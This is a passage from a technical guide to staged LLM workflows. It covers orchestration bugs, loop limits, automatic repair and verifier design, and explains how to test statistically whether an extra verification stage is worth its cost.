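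Dennis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle simulated customer conversations by following a flowchart. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole flowchart. In the other, an orchestrator built with the LangGraph framework supplied the instructions one step at a time and made an extra model call to choose each branch. They ran 200 conversations per condition for each of three procedures. A conversation counted as a failure if a model acting as judge gave it 3 or less out of 5 for completing the procedure.

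| Procedure | Steps in flowchart | Failures, whole flowchart in prompt | Failures, LangGraph | Model calls per conversation | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24.0% | 8.7 vs 10.8 | $0.10 vs $0.08 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9.0% | 6.9 vs 9.4 | $0.08 vs $0.05 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5.0% | 17.0% | 10.0 vs 17.3 | $0.22 vs $0.17 |

In the last two columns, the first figure is for the version with the whole flowchart in the prompt. The orchestrated version made more calls but was cheaper because it didn't resend the flowchart with each call. Its failures included skipped phases, conversations that ended too early and loops in which it repeated a question to the customer.

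These results are compatible with Imprompt's. Sonnet is far more capable than the models Wu and colleagues used, and a capable model can apparently follow a 55-step flowchart most of the time. Also, the faults arose where a model had to interpret a whole conversation to pick one of several branches. In a draft-then-verify classifier, the branch depends on one word, KEEP or CHANGE, which code can check without another model call.

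A single prompt may be reliable enough for a short workflow with a strong model. Separate calls are still needed to hide the draft from the verifier or to make sure a check runs every time.

### Bugs in the orchestrator

Code that controls the order of steps can also have faults. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 problem reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks for building workflows. They classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning the cause lay in how the workflow's stages fit together and was visible without running it. They sorted these bugs into six categories, shown here with examples adapted to draft-then-verify and plan-then-solve prompting.

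| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | The verifier always sends the label back for redrafting, and no path leads to the end. |
| Broken data handoffs | The planner returns a list, but the solver accepts only text. |
| Misrouted dispatch | The program calls a stage named "verify_label", but its name is "verifier". |
| Corrupted shared state | Two verifiers run at once and save to the same variable, which loses one verdict. |
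| Unwired subflows | A checking workflow inside a larger one never receives the customer's message. |
| Role and interrupt violations | The program asks a person to approve a label before there is a draft. |

About a quarter of the bugs could be seen just from how the stages were connected. The other three-quarters depended on how a stage or the framework behaves, for example whether it merges two results that arrive together or keeps only the last. The study doesn't report how many bugs fell into each category.

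Runaway loops can be expensive. Chen and colleagues describe an incident in which an analysis stage and a verification stage kept passing work back and forth until the bill reached $47,000. With a limit, the run should have cost less than $50.

The researchers built APSIS, a static checker that looks for twelve error patterns in a workflow without running it. They tested it on 135 buggy workflows and their repaired versions.

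| Checker | Bugs found | False alarms on repaired versions |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code checker | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read the connections | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5, asked to find bugs | 80% | 54% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

So a workflow that passes its framework's checks may still contain any of these bugs. When APSIS looked only at the connections, it found 50% of them. Its 84% detection rate would probably be lower for workflow failures in general, because the test included only bugs that leave a trace in the code, and the patterns came from the same collection of reports as those bugs.

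APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in projects already in use, and the maintainers have fixed 33 of them. One workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. Another had a step limit, but the program could never reach the line that enforced it.

Where a loop's limit is placed matters as much as whether it has one. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 projects for loops that could repeat costly actions indefinitely. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, under 1% of those scanned, but their scan couldn't detect loops that fail to progress for reasons not visible in the code.

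In one project, the program called the model again whenever a reply included a web search request. A command to stop ended only the inner loop, which went through the requests in a single reply. The outer loop continued as long as replies included search requests, and each round added more text to the prompt.

The same mistake is easy to make in draft-then-verify. A limit of two revisions won't stop a separate loop that keeps calling the verifier until it returns a readable verdict. As Hou and colleagues argue, a limit works only if it covers the whole path that repeats.

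### The right steps with the wrong data

A workflow can have the right stages in the right order and still pass the wrong data between them. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, models planned disaster-response workflows by choosing from 26 tools and connecting their inputs and outputs. A program rejected plans whose connections broke the tools' rules. One plan followed every rule but sent a map of segmented objects to a landslide detector that needed the original image.

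The researchers generated many plans for each task and took the most common one. In 265 cases that plan was wrong, even though a correct one had also been generated. They audited 60 of these cases and found real errors in 57, of which 35 were wrong tool choices and 22 were wrong connections. Of all 265 chosen plans, 73 used the right tools in the right order, but 68 of those connected a step to the wrong input. All 265 cases were failures, so the figures don't show how often such errors occur overall.

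Asking a model to look for these errors introduced more mistakes than it fixed. A verifier given the tools' specifications corrected 90 wrong choices among the leading plans but overturned 175 right ones.

In a classifier, code can prevent the simplest version of this fault by storing an ID with each message, draft and verdict, and blocking any attempt to combine a verdict with a draft that belongs to another message.

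### Automatic repair

Once a workflow has failed, another program can try to repair it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, built a system called FlowFixer, which works from the record of a failed run:

1. A language model writes testable rules for each stage. They cover what the stage must receive and return, which stages must run before it, and how its output should relate to the original request.
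2. The system tests the rules against the record. It suspects stages that broke many rules, and gives extra weight to early stages because their errors can spread.
3. It picks a likely cause from a fixed list, which includes endless loops, faulty conditions and missing input checks.
4. It edits the workflow, checks the edit without running it and then runs the new version on the inputs that caused the failure.

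The researchers tested FlowFixer on 443 failures from Dify, Coze and n8n, three platforms where people build workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of them, compared with 59.4% for the best of six other methods. FlowFixer identified the responsible stage in 84.4% of cases and the cause in 87.9% of those, so it got both right about 74% of the time.

A repair counted as successful if the workflow then ran correctly on the inputs that had failed. The repair could still have broken cases that used to work, so anyone using such a tool should also rerun some of those.

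Of the edits that the pre-run check rejected, 99.7% failed when the researchers ran them, and the check caught 84.6% of all bad edits. One rejected edit had added a stage to validate the user's input, but the next stage still took its input from the start of the workflow, bypassing the validation. Most of the bad edits that the check missed involved the limits of a model or an outside tool, which only a real run could reveal.

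Of the stages FlowFixer changed, 47% were model calls and only 11% were logic and control stages. In workflows like these, correcting the order of the steps would not fix most failures.

### A draft-then-verify loop that always stops

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends that every loop have named end states, a test for lack of progress and a ceiling on its cost, and that it never count an error as a success. The advice doesn't rest on an experiment, but each part answers one of the faults above. The following pseudocode applies it to the customer messages:

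```
 1  LABELS = {"billing", "technical", "account"}
 2  classify(message):
 3    calls_left = 6
 4    rejected = empty set
 5    ask(prompt, allowed):
 6      while calls_left > 0:
 7        calls_left = calls_left - 1
 8        answer = last line of call_model(prompt, 30-second limit)
 9        if answer is in allowed: return answer
10      return NONE
11    repeat at most 2 times:
12      draft = ask(draft_prompt(message), LABELS)
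13      if draft is NONE or draft is in rejected: leave the loop
14      verdict = ask(verify_prompt(message, draft), {"KEEP", "CHANGE"})
15      if verdict is "KEEP": return draft, "verified"
16      if verdict is NONE: leave the loop
17      add draft to rejected
18    return NONE, "send to a person"
```

The verdict is typed, meaning the program accepts only KEEP or CHANGE. If a model call fails or takes too long, `call_model` returns an empty reply, which the program treats like any other unreadable answer.

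| Lines | Fault prevented |
|---|---|
| 3, 6, 7 | Endless retries. The six calls cover drafts, verdicts and repeated attempts at either. |
| 8 | A single call that never finishes. |
| 9, 10 | An unreadable label or verdict reaching the next stage. |
| 11 | Endless redrafting. |
| 12 | Stale input. The new draft starts from the message alone, without the rejected draft. |
| 4, 13, 17 | Verifying a missing draft, or returning to a label the verifier has already rejected. |
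| 14, 15 | Skipped verification. The program can return a label only after a KEEP verdict on that label. |
| 16 | The wrong branch. An unreadable verdict counts as neither approval nor rejection. |
| 18 | An error passed on as a normal answer. |

For the message about the double charge, the first draft might be "technical" and the verdict might be CHANGE. If the second draft is "billing" and its verdict is KEEP, the program returns "billing" after four calls. If the second draft is "technical" again, the program stops after three calls and sends the message to a person. If the verifier never gives a readable verdict, the program stops after six calls.

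Line 15 is easy to get wrong. A programmer might write "if the verdict is not CHANGE, return the draft", which passes every ordinary test but approves the draft whenever the verdict is unreadable.

The drafting call needs some randomness, because at temperature 0 the second draft would usually match the first and the program would send nearly every rejected message to a person. A company that wants people to review every rejected label can change the 2 in line 11 to 1.

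The same structure works for plan-then-solve. At line 9, the program would accept a plan only if it had numbered steps and no new numbers. It would accept the solver's reply only if it ended with an "Answer:" line or PLAN ERROR. After a PLAN ERROR, the program would request one new plan.

This design lets a programmer test the control flow without a model, although the verifier can still approve a wrong label. The programmer can replace `call_model` with a function that returns prepared replies, such as a verdict of CHANGE every time, an unreadable verdict or nothing. In each case, the program should stop within six calls and send the message to a person.

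## Testing whether the extra stage is worth its cost

A staged pipeline that helps one model may do nothing for another, so a company has to test it on its own model and data. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared staged pipelines with a single prompt on 635 rules that models had to turn into workflows. With GPT-5.3-chat, every pipeline beat the single prompt, one of them by 24.3 points. With Claude Opus, two pipelines scored significantly lower on one measure because a strict scoring program penalised answers that were logically equivalent to the reference. A company therefore has to test its scoring program as well.

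### Run both methods on the same items

1. Settle the simpler prompt, the workflow and the code that extracts answers on development data, which are labelled items kept apart from the final test.
2. Write down the smallest gain that would justify the workflow's cost.
3. Run both methods on the same held-out items, which nobody has used to adjust either method.
4. For each item, record both answers, the input and output tokens, the delay, and whether each output was valid.
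5. Count the repairs (items that only the workflow gets right) and the breaks (items that only the simpler prompt gets right).

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) followed much the same procedure in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. They tested whether a stronger model could pick the right answer from four solutions by a small one. They chose the stronger model and the decision rule on 357 items made from GSM8K problems, and required a gain of at least 3 points over a majority vote. On 813 other items, the method scored 94.1% and the majority vote scored 88.8%.

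An invalid output counts as a wrong answer, but it needs its own column in the log. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a pipeline that rewrites an answer as a proof, which other model calls, the judges, then accept or reject. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 12 ended in execution errors and another 52 never reached a judge because the rewritten proof was invalid. Recording all 64 as rejections would make the judges look too strict.

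Delay also needs its own column, because it doesn't always rise with the number of tokens. Several samples for a vote can be generated at the same time, but a verifier can't start until the draft is finished.

### Check whether the gain could be chance

Suppose a company runs both methods on 500 messages:

| | Workflow right | Workflow wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler prompt right | 392 | 18 |
| Simpler prompt wrong | 30 | 60 |

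The workflow repairs 30 answers and breaks 18, so accuracy rises from 82.0% to 84.4%, a gain of 2.4 points. McNemar's test shows whether such a difference could easily be chance:

χ² = (repairs − breaks)² / (repairs + breaks) = 12² / 48 = 3.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that if the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The usual standard is 5%, which requires a statistic of at least 3.84, so the company hasn't established a gain. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here the corrected statistic is 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.11.

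The test excludes the 452 messages on which both methods were right or both were wrong, since those can't show which method is better. When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates the p-value directly. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method repairs 8 of 20 items and breaks 1, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

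The workflow may still be useful despite the p-value of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to +5.1 points, which includes gains the company might be willing to pay for. If the true gain is 2.4 points and the methods keep disagreeing this often, a test on 500 messages has about a 40% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the company would need about 1,300 messages. It should choose the number in advance, because adding messages until the p-value drops below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely.

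Even a well-established gain may not justify the extra tokens. If the simpler prompt uses 300 tokens per message and the workflow uses 900, the workflow uses 300,000 more tokens on the 500 messages. It gets 12 more messages right, which is 25,000 extra tokens for each one.

### Give the simpler method the same budget

The workflow in this example uses three times as many tokens as the simpler prompt. The company could instead spend that budget on a vote over three answers, a higher reasoning setting or a better model. Each of these is an equal-budget baseline, a simpler method that may spend as much as the workflow. If the vote also scores 84.4%, the verifier has added nothing that repeated sampling couldn't provide.

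In their 2023 plan-and-solve experiments, Wang and colleagues showed how much sampling several responses can improve accuracy. They tested zero-shot CoT and PS+, their longer planning prompt, first with one response per problem and then with a vote over ten.

| Dataset | CoT, one response | PS+, one response | CoT, ten responses | PS+, ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.4% | 58.7% | 70.7% | 73.7% |
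| SVAMP | 69.9% | 75.7% | 81.7% | 84.4% |

On GSM8K, sampling ten responses and taking a vote added 14.3 points to CoT, while planning added 3.0 points to the sampled version. (The 58.7% comes from the sampling experiment. The paper's main table gives 59.3%.) The budgets weren't equal, because ten responses cost about ten times as much as one, while a planning instruction adds only a little text. A planning instruction can therefore be worth adding to a vote, but a workflow that makes several extra calls for planning should have to outperform voting.

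The budget can be counted in output tokens, total tokens or money. Gupta and colleagues' pipeline used as many output tokens per problem as about 8 ordinary attempts, but as many total tokens as about 19, because its calls had long inputs. When the models differ in price, money is a better measure than tokens.

Self-consistency made 8 attempts at each of 100 graduate-level science questions and answered only when enough attempts agreed. It answered 35 questions and got 82.9% of those right. The pipeline answered the same share and got 87.6% right, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to +18.5 points, which includes zero. The pipeline's accuracy was 31 points higher than that of the solver's first answers, 56.3% of which were right, but most of that gain was available from voting and declining to answer when the votes were split.

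Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made the equal-budget comparison over a wide range of budgets. One model wrote S solutions to each problem and checked each of them V times, and the program returned the solution with the best average verdict. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost, measured in solutions, is:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

If one check takes twice as much compute as generating one solution (λ = 2), four solutions checked 32 times each take as much compute as 260 unchecked ones. When the researchers ignored the compute used for checking, a Llama 3.1 8B verifier trained for the task matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. When they included it, verification needed 8 times as much compute to match self-consistency on competition mathematics, and 128 times as much to beat self-consistency's best result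 by 3.8%.

The pattern was similar for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, where verification needed 4 times as much compute as voting to match it and 16 times as much to improve on it by 2.5%. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. As the compute budget grew, it worked best to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks of each, by about 3.7 times and 2.5 times respectively for ten times the compute, based on the fitted curves.

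### Choose a verifier that differs from the solver

In those experiments, the same model produced and checked the answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) examined how the choice of verifier changes the result. The study used 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Twenty-one had been trained further to follow instructions or reason, and the other 16 were base models.

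The nine tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME), everyday knowledge, graduate-level science, two sets of academic knowledge questions, Sudoku, logic puzzles and matrix multiplication. Each verifier received a problem and an answer, generated reasoning about them and then labeled the answer correct or incorrect.

The study's main measure is verifier gain, which is the precision of the verifier's approvals minus the solver's accuracy. Let a be the solver's accuracy, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then:

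verifier gain = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f) − a

If the solver is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) is 0.76 / 0.84, or 90.5%. The verifier gain is therefore 10.5 points, which is how much accuracy improves if the solver retries until the verifier accepts an answer, with no limit on attempts. Lu and colleagues tested retries with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts, and verifier gain predicted the measured improvements well. A company can therefore use a single round of checking to estimate the improvement from retries.

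Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models in other families. More accurate solvers did not gain more from self-verification. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family. Across families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

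Training that improves reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at verifying other model families' solutions, but they gained less from checking their own. This is probably because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

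Checking across model families may look better partly because the solvers in those comparisons are weaker. A model that is right 90% of the time can raise its accuracy by at most 10 points by checking its own answers, but it can raise the accuracy of a model that is right half the time by up to 50. A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on knowledge questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Classifying customer messages is probably more like the knowledge questions, since the verifier has to apply the same definitions to the same message.

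Agrawal and colleagues kept the solutions, the prompt and the decision rule the same and changed only the verifier. When the small models (4 to 12 billion parameters) checked their own solutions, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with a majority vote. With the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points, and by 5.6 to 12.7 points when that model could reason freely instead of filling in a structured form.

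A verifier's verdict has to be strong evidence to justify overruling a vote. In the development data, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. To overturn a three-to-one vote, the verifier's approval would therefore have to be about 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. It was only 1.6 times as likely for the small models checking themselves on GSM8K, but 47.5 times as likely for gpt-oss-120b.

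But Agrawal and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-120b as the solver. Anyone who pays for a stronger verifier should also test how well it answers the questions directly. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found cases in which a verifier did no better at choosing among answers than at answering by itself. In those cases, using it as the solver was cheaper and more accurate.

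### Use a pilot to divide the budget

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared fixed rules for allocating a budget, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. A method that estimated the solvers' and verifiers' error rates from a small labelled pilot came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting.

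The benefit of additional checks can depend on the dataset. Iyengar compared checking each solution once with taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a model chosen at random from a set of eight. On MATH-500, using nine verdicts instead of one changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. On graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 solutions to choose from and by 4.8 points with 64.

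The pilot also has to match how the company will use the verifier's verdict. On a set of software repairs, an agent with one attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. When a verifier filtered its repairs, success fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent couldn't try again. In the earlier example, success would fall from 80% to 76% if a rejected answer counted as a failure and the solver had no second attempt. Verifier gain doesn't show this loss because it is calculated as if the solver had unlimited attempts.

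### Verify only doubtful answers

Selective verification, which checks only the answers most likely to be wrong, saves money and can make a harmful verifier useful. The earlier verifier, with a repair rate of 30% and a break rate of 5%, lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 91.75% when it checked every label. If the 100 labels out of 1,000 that the classifier is least confident about include 25 of the 50 mistakes, checking only those 100 repairs 7.5 labels and breaks 3.75 on average, which raises accuracy by about 0.4 points. The gain disappears if the break rate on these labels is 10%, which is a real risk because models are easier to sway when they are unsure.

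The method depends on how well confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores give 1. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares several sources of confidence for Qwen3-32B, averaging the results over four text classification datasets.

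| Source of confidence | AUROC | Cost compared with the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 4.0× |
| Probability of the label | 0.623 | 1.0× |
| Confidence the model states | 0.661 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence, weighted by token probabilities | 0.670 | 1.7× |
| Average stated confidence over four answers | 0.678 | 6.8× |
| Stated confidence in the two likeliest labels | 0.689 | 2.3× |

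None of these is a strong signal, and agreement among four answers is one of the most expensive and least informative. Stated confidence also gives a company few thresholds to choose from. On film reviews, Qwen used only eight values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. One threshold set aside 23.6% of the labels and left the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% required the next threshold, which set aside 39.7%. Weighting the stated numbers by token probabilities reduced the share set aside to 28.1%, though not every provider makes these probabilities available.

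A verifying call can supply a confidence score. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small models judge their own multiple-choice answers as true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score. On school science questions, this score gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for a score based on the average probability of the answer's tokens. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen-7B's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and a distilled DeepSeek model's fell from 0.614 to 0.494, no better than chance. For those questions, a different way of adding up the token probabilities, which needs no second call, was often the better choice.

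Combining several signals may work better. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) trained a small statistical model on seven signals, including how far four sampled answers agreed and how long they were. The model scored 0.833 on 100 answers. Only 3 of the 50 answers with the highest confidence scores were wrong, so checking the other 50 would have covered 35 of the 38 mistakes. The paper used cross-validation to train and test the model on the same 100 answers, so the result needs confirming on new data.

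Agrawal and colleagues used a simpler rule and called the verifier only when the four solutions disagreed. This rule skipped verification for 74.1% of the GSM8K problems. On a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, it skipped verification for only 10.1%, and 46.2% of those unanimous answers were wrong. The share of problems that skip verification is therefore a poor guide to a rule's safety, and a company should audit a sample of the answers that its own rule doesn't send to the verifier.

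### Plan only long problems

A company could also use the planning stage only on problems that seem to need many steps. The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, splitting GSM8K problems into simpler questions helped most on the longer ones. But PS+ helped more on AddSub, whose problems are short, than on GSM8K.

The number of steps isn't known until someone solves the problem, so a program has to use a substitute, such as the number of quantities in the question. The company can choose a cutoff by counting repairs and breaks separately for short and long problems in its development data. It should then test the combined system, which uses planning above the cutoff and the simpler prompt below it, as a single method on the held-out problems. Choosing the cutoff from the held-out results would make the gain look larger than it is.
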